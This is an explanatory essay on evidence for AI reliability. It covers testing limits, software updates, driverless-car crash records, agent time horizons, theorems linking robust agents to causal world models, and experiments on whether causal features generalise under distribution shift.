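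Staged release relies on large failures showing up quickly. Suppose North has a radiologist read every image alongside the classifier for the first weeks with a new scanner. Since 99% of North's patients have pneumonia and B now calls them all healthy, the first patient would very probably expose the failure. But if a fault affected only one image in 1,000, the radiologist would have to read about 3,000 images, by the rule of three, to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

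Monitoring applies the same idea for as long as the system is in use, but it works only if someone eventually learns the right answers. A missed pneumonia usually becomes apparent within days, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

For some systems, no feasible amount of testing before use is enough. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly decide what risk is acceptable and set a less strict requirement at the start of a system's working life. They prefer this to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

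Testers use stress tests to look for failures before anyone is at risk. D'Amour and colleagues recommend splitting the results by subgroup, testing on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, and changing single examples to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Splitting the results only by hospital would miss B's fault, but the other two methods could expose it. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a stress test, that test no longer provides independent evidence that the model is reliable, and the same is true of an ordinary test.

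Grote and colleagues describe making models robust as largely trial and error, guided by knowledge of the field. They also treat robustness as relative to a range of changes and to how much accuracy people are willing to lose. Claims of this kind are modest but testable. For example, a hospital can check whether a model loses no more than two points of accuracy on any of five specified scanners.

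### When the system itself changes

An update replaces the system whose record people were relying on, even though the population stays the same. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new fault might be. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards.

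Retraining a learned model is usually a larger change than fixing a line of code, because it may alter the model's response to any input. The experiments with random seeds show that even retraining on identical data can produce different behaviour on unfamiliar cases. Adding new training data can also lower accuracy, either overall or for the worst-served group, as it sometimes did in research cited by Hatherley (2025) in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*.

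Part of the old version's record can still carry over to the new one. If the old version is wrong on 1% of cases and the new one gives a different answer on 0.5%, the new one can be wrong on at most 1.5%. Developers can measure how often the versions disagree on any number of ordinary cases without knowing the right answers. The method works only for the population they sample, and two versions that agree on familiar scanners may disagree on a new one.

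Users also keep an informal record of a system, learning through use when to rely on it and when to check it. Hatherley reports that updates can disrupt this knowledge, so that the person and the machine together do much worse until the person adapts. He also describes a doctor who enters the same details for two equivalent patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The later diagnosis isn't necessarily better. If North and South each retrain their copy on local patients, the doctor could get the same conflict by using the system at both hospitals.

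Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

### Driverless cars

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously and had been in 11 crashes. Researchers could say the cars might have fewer minor crashes than human drivers, but the distance was too short to conclude anything about injuries or deaths. Google's project has since become Waymo, whose cars now carry passengers without a driver, and the record is much more informative.

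In 2025 Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison based on 56.7 million driverless miles in four American cities. They counted 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. This is strong evidence about crashes that are common enough to count, but it is no evidence of a lower death rate. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would cause an average of 0.6 deaths over that distance, and would more likely than not cause none. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued for years that fleets have not driven far enough to show whether they kill fewer people.

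The comparison is also open to argument. Waymo employees carried it out, although they used crash data that companies have to report to the government. Human crashes are harder to count because drivers don't report all of them. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, so the result depends on how researchers correct for the missing ones. The human average also includes drunk drivers and cars older than Waymo's. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. City officials deciding whether to admit the cars want to compare them with the city's current drivers, while an engineer may want to compare the software with a sober, attentive person.

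The RAND calculation has critics. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's defence of it, which says the calculation is right if distance without accidents is the only evidence, and if both the system and the way people use it stay the same. Neither condition holds for a working fleet. Companies also have evidence from simulations, test tracks and records of near misses. They update the software and move into new cities with different weather, which makes the old miles less relevant.

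Waymo's handling of school buses illustrates both problems. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its stop sign out. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past its stopped buses and had kept doing so after the company changed the software. Waymo then issued a recall. A count of crashes would not have revealed the fault, because the cars were passing the buses without hitting anyone.

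### AI agents at 50% and 80%

Agents that write software or do research get tasks of very different lengths, so a single success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. METR, an American research organisation, therefore measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%.

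The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. These are METR's first estimates for two models from November 2025, which newer models have since overtaken:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 looks far ahead in the first column and slightly behind in the second. The estimates are also rough, with METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon running from under 2 hours to over 20.

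The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of such results, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its 80% horizon would then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. The measured figures are 20% for the first AI model and 9% for the second, so a constant risk per minute doesn't fit them well. One likely reason is that an agent finds some kinds of task difficult at any length. On Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of less than two minutes, and the measured curves suggest an even shorter limit. Checking this directly would take many tasks, because showing a 99% success rate takes about 300 successes in a row, and METR's original collection had 170 tasks of all lengths.

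*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements on its broader measures of reliability. In particular, an average success rate hides differences in consistency. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts. One has an 80% chance on every task, so it gets a given task right five times in a row only 33% of the time. The other always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Most users would prefer the second agent, because they could learn from a few trial runs which tasks to do themselves.

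## Whether robust behaviour implies a model of the world

Pearl and Marcus both argued that a system can't stay dependable in changing conditions without a model of how its environment works, but they did not prove it. Since 2024 other researchers have proved several theorems close to this claim, which are the strongest results supporting the view that understanding is necessary. The theorems are about agents, meaning any systems that choose among actions in pursuit of a goal. Each theorem shows that if an agent does well across a very wide range of conditions or goals, someone who saw all its choices could work out from them how its environment behaves.

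The idea goes back to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The result became famous as the good regulator theorem, but the proof shows less than the title suggests. As Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025), the proof concerns regulators that keep their environment as predictable as possible. Under strong assumptions, such a regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, and Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pattern as a model. The response may even be the same in every state, so a heater that is always on could count as a model.

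The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can do without an internal one if it keeps looking and reacting. A thermostat works this way, keeping a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows without any model of the weather. A convincing proof that robust behaviour requires a model has to identify something that a thermostat can't do.

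### Decisions under many shifts

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis. Its environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, such as whether the patient has flu and whether she has pneumonia. An intervention is a change to a variable from outside, such as a vaccine that prevents all flu. Their theorem uses local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, and mixtures, which apply different interventions to randomly chosen shares of the cases. Each decision receives a score, and the agent's regret is how far its average score falls short of the best achievable in the same conditions.

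The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't retrain after it. Having this information makes the task easier, which strengthens the result. An agent that copes with unknown shifts could also cope with known ones by ignoring the information, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

Suppose an agent's regret is low under every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score, including which variables influence which and how strongly. The model is exact if the regret is zero, and for small regrets its error grows in proportion to the regret. The exceptions include finely balanced cases, such as a variable that makes the score more erratic without changing its average. They also prove the converse,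 that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

An invented example shows how the proof works. In some town, 20% of people have flu. Pneumonia develops in 30% of people with flu and 5% of the others, and nothing else affects both illnesses. An agent has to say whether a randomly chosen person has pneumonia, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can't see the person and knows only which interventions have taken place. An observer who knows the scoring rule, but none of the percentages, can find them all from the agent's answers:

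1. The observer asks about a population in which everyone has flu. The agent answers "healthy", which reveals only that the share with pneumonia, p, is below one half.
2. The observer chooses a second population with a different best answer, here one in which everyone has pneumonia, and mixes the two. If a share q of the people come from the flu population, the share with pneumonia in the mixture is qp + (1 − q).
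3. The observer raises q from 0 to 1. The agent answers "pneumonia" at first, and its answer flips to "healthy" when the share with pneumonia drops to one half. Solving qp + (1 − q) = ½ gives p = 1 − 1/(2q). The flip comes at q = 0.714, so p is 30%.
4. The observer does the same with a population in which nobody has flu. Now the flip comes at q = 0.526, which gives 5%. Since changing flu changes pneumonia, flu must be a cause of it.
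5. Finally, the observer uses the town as it is. The flip comes at q = 0.556, so 10% of people have pneumonia overall. If f is the share with flu, then 0.3f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.1, which gives f = 20%.

The observer now has the complete causal model, although the agent has only ever output "pneumonia" or "healthy". For longer chains of causes, the proof works backwards from the score, one cause at a time.

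The more regret the agent is allowed, the less precisely the observer can estimate the pneumonia rates. If the agent's accuracy may fall two percentage points short of the best possible, its answer can flip anywhere between q = 0.70 and q = 0.73, and the observer can only place the rate among people with flu between about 29% and 31%. If it may fall 20 points short, the observer can only place that rate between 13% and 42%, and the rate among people without flu between 0% and 21%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't tell whether flu causes pneumonia.

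The theorem also limits what an agent can learn from passive data. Suppose it has only the town's medical records, which show how often flu and pneumonia occur together. The same records could come from a town where pneumonia makes people prone to flu. In that town, 10% of people would have pneumonia, and flu would affect 60% of them and about 16% of everyone else. If a vaccine eliminated flu, pneumonia would fall to 5% in the first town and stay at 10% in the second. No training procedure can predict both outcomes correctly from the records alone, however many there are. The agent needs another source of information about causes, such as experiments, data from other conditions, or assumptions that its developers build in.

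Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a new treatment. She can't make random decisions to see what happens. To judge the patients' risks well, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. They argue that a medical AI that copes equally well with such moves must have learned a similarly accurate causal model.

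### Goals that take many steps

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment with a finite number of states. An action in one state leads to another state with some probability, and a world model here is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities. The environment's rules stay the same, but the goals vary. A goal has depth n if the agent has to achieve up to n sub-goals in order. The agent has failure rate d if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best possible. If the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time and d is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 54% of the time.

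From the choices of such an agent, an observer can calculate an estimate of each transition probability whose error is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth n | Largest error if d = 0.1 | Largest error if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The first row is uninformative, because no estimate between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.5 away from the true value. Greater depth makes the estimate more accurate. Even if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, but does so on every goal of depth 501, its behaviour reveals the probability to within 0.10.

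The proof again relies on finding the point at which a choice switches. Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a slippery box on 30% of tries, and the robot can do nothing to change this. The observer gives it a goal it can meet in two ways: press a green button and then lift the box at most k times in ten tries, or press a red button and then lift it more than k times in ten. If k is 2, the chance of at most two lifts is 38%, so the best robot presses red. If k is 3, the chance of at most three lifts is 65%, so it presses green. The switch comes at 3 out of 10, so the observer estimates the chance of a lift as 0.3. Each try uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. Deeper goals allow more tries, which makes the estimate more precise.

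A thermostat fails this test because it only reacts to what it senses, and the robot has to choose a button before the first try, when there is nothing to react to. Brooks's method of looking again before every step doesn't help when the agent can't take back its choice. Counting lifts is an artificial goal, but the same kind of choice comes up in ordinary work. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine in many steps, any of which may go wrong, or look for an engineer. To choose well, the robot needs some idea of how likely each plan is to succeed.

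Agents that only pursue immediate goals don't need a model. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that even if an agent is optimal on every goal it must reach with its next action, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose the same gripper whether the two available succeeded 90% and 80% of the time, or 2% and 1%. Much the same is true of a classifier in unchanging conditions, and B's 99% accuracy shows how well such a classifier can do. Richens and Everitt could recover a model from single decisions only because they kept changing the conditions.

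The two theorems therefore imply that an agent needs more knowledge to handle new conditions than to pursue new goals in familiar ones. An agent can plan perfectly in a fixed environment if it knows how likely each combination of flu and pneumonia is after each of its actions, even if it doesn't know which illness causes the other. An agent that faces every possible shift does need to know this.

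Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the model's average error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the theorem's conclusion can hold even when agents fail at some goals, at least in a very small world.

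### Weaker assumptions

The original theorems leave out many realistic situations because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the things its score depends on. This assumption is reasonable for diagnosis but not for driving. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) points out that a self-driving car takes up a lane and so alters the traffic around it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information to work out the best behaviour for other agents in the same environment.

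Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided the agent's failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses between two buttons by tossing a coin always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices give no information about the environment.

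Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the observer asks the robot to achieve either one lift or a run of failed tries. The best robot chooses three failures in a row (a 34% chance) over one lift (30%), but one lift over four failures in a row (24%). From these two choices alone, the observer can work out that the probability of a lift is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

When extended to hidden states, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, an odd consequence that Cifuentes acknowledges. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. In such a world, the best the agent can do after pressing the button is move around at random until it has made enough tries, and there is no penalty for how long this takes. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it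 could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A hospital normally judges a system by outcomes that somebody can eventually observe, so goals about observations are probably closer to practice.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a requirement of low average regret over a set of test goals. This is a much more natural way to describe a real system, which will do badly on some tasks. The results also cover agents that act at random and agents that can't see everything. If an agent that can't see everything has low average regret, its memory must distinguish situations that look alike but require different predictions. However, low average regret doesn't in general reveal the hidden states' transition probabilities.

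Low average regret is a weaker assumption and supports a weaker conclusion. In the original theorem, the error shrinks towards zero as goals get deeper, but Nayebi's bound on the average error always stays above the average regret. In a world with 20 states, even an average regret of 5% may be uninformative. Each action's probabilities over the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 5%. An agent that always bets that a transition will be rare therefore has an average regret of only about 5% in long tests, though its bets give no information about where any action leads. Larger worlds require lower regret to rule this out, and real environments have far more than 20 states.

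### Applying the theorems to a tested system

The theorems assume success under every shift of a certain kind, or on a whole family of goals, which no finite set of tests can establish. Even a large test on random cases measures accuracy under only one set of conditions, and each value of q in the flu example is a different set. A hospital that has tested a system on five scanners and three groups of patients therefore can't use the theorems to infer that the system has a causal model. Anyone who knew that the system would do well under every shift could rely on it without asking whether it has such a model.

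Classifier A stayed accurate when North changed its scanner, but this partial success implies little, because it covers one shift out of an unlimited number. Richens and Everitt also exclude tasks in which a single rule is best in all conditions. An agent that sees everything its score depends on needs to know nothing about how those things come about. An adding machine, for example, stays right however often each number occurs, because the answer to 55 + 71 depends only on the two numbers. Likewise, if the visible lung tissue always determined the diagnosis, A could use one fixed rule everywhere and would not need a model of disease.

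People don't meet the theorem's standard either. A radiologist who moves from North, where 99% of patients have pneumonia, to a screening programme where 1% do may suspect it too readily for a while, but few of us would conclude that she doesn't understand lungs. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller set of shifts must have part of the causal model. This seems likely, but their theorem doesn't identify which part.

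The conclusion also need not hold for a system that keeps learning. The doctor on the new ward had no feedback, but a hospital can recalibrate its classifier every month using confirmed diagnoses. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will have to learn as it goes when nobody can learn an environment's workings in advance.

The theorems are more useful in reverse. If a system's training data can't settle which way a causal link runs, and nothing else in its design does, some shift will make it go wrong. Developers can draw this conclusion without testing the system, and it gives them a reason to distrust a perfect score from a system trained only on passive records. But they can't infer from it which shift will cause the failure or whether that shift will ever happen. Some shifts are realistic, such as a vaccine eliminating flu, but much of the proof depends on mixed interventions that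 nobody will ever carry out, such as giving pneumonia to a random 29% of the population.

Richens and colleagues, and Nayebi after them, also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. This assumption matters more for safety because it rules out any event the agent can't undo, such as a fatal crash or the death of a patient. Their bound is also weak for rare events. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing damage, then for goals of depth 501 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the recovered model might put the chance of damage at zero. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without having learned the rate of rare disasters, which is also hard to measure by testing.

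### Recovering a model and having one

The theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. They allow for agents that don't themselves represent the environment, just as a reader could work out the length of the lunar month from a tide table that contains no representation of the Moon. An observer does the reconstruction, and in the flu example the observer also had to know the scoring rule and which variables exist. Richens and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses a world model to plan.

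The agent in the town might store only a rule such as "if q is below 0.714, say pneumonia". Someone who knows how to convert that number can work out that flu leads to pneumonia 30% of the time, so in one sense the agent has recorded that rate. But it may have nothing that stands for flu and no way to use the rate for anything else. Block's conversation machine raises the same difficulty. A long enough list of the best decision in each situation, to whatever precision a tester can check, would meet the theorem's conditions as well as a compact model would. Brooks could therefore accept all the theorems, since he denied only that robots need explicit internal models.

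The recovered model is still more than an interpretation that the observer reads into the behaviour, because in these theorems it has to be approximately right about the world. By contrast, the statistician Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe them as if they came from beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs might be completely wrong. If a robot's choices encode a 30% success rate and the true rate is 30%, that information must have come from training, its designers or experience. Since a network's internal activity produces its choices, the activity must also contain that information in some form, however scattered. Finding out whether the information forms anything like a model requires looking inside the network.

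The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has, so poor performance on these tests does not prove that the agent lacks a model of its environment. An agent might represent its environment accurately but plan badly, and it would then fail too often for the theorem to apply.

### What the recovered model leaves out

Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. The model in Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the variables that influence the score. If a hospital scores an agent on diagnosis and varies only the scanners and the mix of patients, the agent does not need to know what antibiotics do. It could be wrong about how an image would look after a week of treatment without lowering its score.

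The theorems also don't cover what would have happened to a particular person under a different action. In Pearl's terms, they cover interventions but not counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of where each action leads doesn't in general determine what a different action would have done on the same occasion. An exception is a world without chance, where the state and the action completely determine what comes next. Likewise, the clinic's records couldn't show whether exercise would have saved the older woman. An agent that advises patients about the future could be optimal without being able to answer such questions.

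Richens and Everitt write that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where they take understanding to mean having learned a causal model of the system. Whether we should accept the word depends on what we mean by it. If we mean conscious comprehension, the theorems are irrelevant. The man in Searle's room could follow a rulebook that gave the best diagnosis under every shift, and an outside observer could recover a causal model of lung disease from his answers, without the man having any idea that the symbols concerned lungs.

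The theorems more strongly support a link between reliable generalisation and understanding if understanding means the ability to answer what-if questions. But their premise already includes much of that ability, since an agent that decides well under every shift can choose the right action when conditions change. The proof adds that the agent's decisions must agree with one accurate causal model. It doesn't follow that the agent could state any part of that model or explain a decision to a doctor.

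On Beckmann and Queloz's view, understanding grows when a system replaces many separate facts with connections between them. The theorems apply equally to an agent that has done this and to one that stores an enormous list of separate facts. They also apply regardless of how the agent acquired its abilities, so Chollet could accept the proofs and still call the agent unintelligent if it had needed a million years of practice in the same town.

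## Whether models built on causes hold up better on real data

The theorems concern agents that cope with every shift of a certain kind. A hospital or welfare office usually faces one particular change, such as a new region or a different group of patients, and the theorems don't show whether a model built on causes does better on the changes that actually occur. Researchers have tested this by training models on one population and counting their errors on another.

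### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables in which each row usually describes a person and each column a feature, such as age or occupation. For each task, they trained models on some groups of cases (the training domain) and tested them on others (the new domain). These are five of the tasks:

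| Prediction | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person have diabetes? | White people | People of other races |
| Does this person over 50 have high blood pressure? | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese |
| Will this diabetic patient be back in hospital within 30 days? | Admitted by referral or transfer | Admitted through the emergency room |
| Is this household's income at least three times the poverty line? | US citizens | Non-citizens |
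| Will this student answer the next question correctly? | About 700 schools | 10 other schools |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, that left 4 of the 25 features: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Obesity is in this set because it contributes to diabetes, and insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Another six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them.

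They then trained about 42,000 models, including neural networks and collections of decision trees, and used only the training domain to tune them and select the best. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the strictly causal features were so uninformative that models using only those features gave nearly everyone the more common answer.

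The causal models were less accurate, and they did not make up for it with steadier accuracy in the new domain. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more with causal features than with all features. Causal features had the smaller drop only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal models were just predicting the more common answer.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reran the comparison on eight of the datasets. Their averages for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, give an idea of the size of the effect:

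| Features | Accuracy in training domain | Accuracy in new domain | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features gained only 0.3 points in the new domain, and a plain neural network lost half a point. So there is strong evidence against restricting a model to the few features that are certain to be causes, but only weak evidence that clear non-causes add much on average.

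Methods designed to learn causes did no better. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, searches for a way of representing the data so that the same prediction rule is best in every training domain. Such a rule is meant to reflect a stable mechanism. Nastl and Hardt tried this method and four others on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. They also ran algorithms designed to discover causes from data. Most runs found no causes, and two of the algorithms identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes. In a preliminary trial on 1,000 cases, another identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

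### When a non-cause helps

A feature that doesn't affect the outcome can still carry information about something that does. Suppose 20% of people in a town smoke, and 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers develop a lung disease (the numbers are invented). The records include whether a person carries a cigarette lighter, as 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers do, but they omit smoking and any other cause strong enough to change a prediction.

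Without the lighter, the best rule is to call everyone healthy, which is right for 76% of people. With it, the best rule is to predict disease for people who carry one, which is right for 80%. Now the developers take both rules to a town where 60% of people smoke:

| Where the rules are used | Call everyone healthy | Use the lighter |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 76% right | 80% right |
| Town with more smokers | 48% right | 77% right |
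| First town, after everyone gets a free lighter | 76% right | 24% right |

The lighter helps in the second town because smokers there carry lighters as often as smokers in the first. It stands in for the missing cause, so the rule that uses it adjusts to the larger number of smokers, which a rule based only on recorded causes cannot do.

Smoking is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded factor that affects both a recorded feature and the outcome. Reddy and colleagues attribute the results on real data to shifts in such factors. They prove that when a hidden confounder's distribution changes between domains, a model that uses only relations that hold in every domain will miss useful information, and that features related to the confounder can recover some of it. In one simulation, the outcome rose with a feature within every domain, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that the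 outcome fell as the feature rose. Several methods designed for distribution shift made the same mistake. Adding a feature that reflected the hidden confounder largely corrected it. In a 2026 presentation of the work, they conclude that non-causal features help a model approximate a stable relation.

Nastl and Hardt found features that may work like the lighter. When they removed the record of which hospital had treated a patient, predictions of sepsis in the new domain became significantly less accurate. They suggest that hospitals serve populations with different risks. Likewise, a person's views on abortion or gun control helped to predict whether they had voted, perhaps because those views indicate how strongly the person's social group expects its members to vote.

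Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation for the results as a whole, but it is harder to confirm because the data don't record the hidden factors. Reddy and colleagues found that inputs, outcomes and the relations between them all changed across domains in the eight datasets, and they take this as a sign of hidden confounding. Other changes could produce the same pattern, such as a state rewriting its rules on who qualifies for food stamps.

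### Mild shifts and missing causes

Causal theory was designed for the case in the bottom row of the lighter table. Under its assumptions, a model that uses all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error, however much the features change. But that model can still be less accurate than another on most of the changes that occur in practice. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), which proposes a causal model for intensive care, acknowledges that non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones lack.

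The 16 tasks may not have included the kind of shift that brings out this advantage. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal features won only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features. The shifts in the real data were not all mild. In the poverty task, the share of households with the training domain's more common answer was 22 percentage points lower in the new domain. But these datasets mostly lack a change like the free lighters, which breaks the link between a feature and whatever it stands in for.

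Such changes do happen. Nestor and colleagues, whose earlier research Nastl and Hardt cite, trained models on a hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital replaced its information system, which changed how staff recorded measurements, and models that used the raw records became much less accurate. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped the records into clinical concepts, so that different measurements of the same bodily quantity counted as one. If those concepts reflect causes, this is evidence for the causal view. It is also evidence that the experts' understanding helped, since the models did not work out the grouping themselves.

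Another reply is that the causal features were incomplete. The theory assumes that the data include every direct cause, but for deaths in hospital Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. The failure of such a short list shouldn't count against the theory. Developers face the same problem, though. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) says that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, but that even a rough idea of the direction of causation can help in choosing a method.

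The mechanisms can change too. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. In their own data, the skill that a school question tested, such as rounding, was the only feature whose removal clearly improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student gets the question right, but the mix of skills differed greatly between the schools.

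Causal knowledge may be more useful for building new features than for choosing which existing ones to keep. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an estimated causal structure to decide how to combine existing features into new ones. On US census data of the kind that supplied four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the system kept 91% to 95% of its performance when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival system that relied on correlations did worse than a model with no new features. CAFE had a larger advantage under artificial changes, but its developers designed those changes to leave the causal mechanisms intact, and causal knowledge should help most under that condition.

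These experiments test whether giving a model causal information helps, not whether the model understands. Still, they count against Pearl's claim that robustness is impossible without a causal model, at least for shifts between regions and social groups. The models that used every feature in the table lost less accuracy than those restricted to known causes. Neither group was robust by a strict standard, since even the models with every feature lost about eight points on average.

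### Accuracy on old and new test sets

Miller and colleagues found a regular pattern that is more encouraging for defenders of track records. They trained more than 3,000 image models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on new ones, using a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The points usually fell close to a straight line. For a standard set of photographs and a newly collected version of it, accuracy on the old set accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new one. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

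The learning method made surprisingly little difference. Nearest neighbours classifies an image by finding the most similar stored examples and copying their answers, much like Chollet's lookup table. On the standard photographs, it followed the same line as the deep networks. So for these shifts, a model's new score, which was usually lower, could be predicted from its ordinary score, whatever kind of model it was.

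These shifts were fairly mild. The new images came from a fresh collection, a later year or a camera in a different place, or had fog added, while the labels kept their meaning. The pattern did not hold for images of breast tissue from a hospital outside the training data, where the staining and imaging were different. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. This case is much closer to North's change of scanner, and accuracy on familiar hospitals was nearly useless for predicting accuracy at the new one.

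Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied the effect of wrong labels in the training data. A model flexible enough to fit every training case has to memorise the wrong labels too, and may use irrelevant features to do so. This does little harm until those features change. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the answer, and gave each label a 50% chance of corruption. Among models that had memorised the whole training set, those that did better on familiar images did worse on new ones. The usual positive relation returned when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had memorised everything.

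Few real datasets are that noisy, so this experiment is better evidence that a reversal is possible than that it is common. The more worrying result is from a simpler simulation with some wrong labels, where adding more training data of the same kind raised accuracy on familiar cases but lowered it on new ones.

### Broader training data

More data and broader data can have different effects. When Miller and colleagues gave models more images from the same collection, both scores rose along the same line. Training a model first on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, changed the line for photographs of wild animals but not for satellite images. It also didn't make the ordinary score a better guide to performance on the breast tissue images.

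The best-known evidence that broad training data helps comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet and released in 2021. CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models on several kinds of new image. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons, including the size of the training set and the use of captions. They concluded that the diversity of the images was the main reason and that the others contributed little or nothing.

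This supports the reply to Marcus that broad enough data make unforeseen cases familiar, but it doesn't show that breadth stops a model from depending on misleading clues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used questions designed around such clues to test models trained on broad collections of images and text, and the best model got 37.9% right. Newer models may do better, and a score like this on a test of difficult cases is compatible with high accuracy on ordinary photographs. The result therefore limits the claim for breadth without refuting it.

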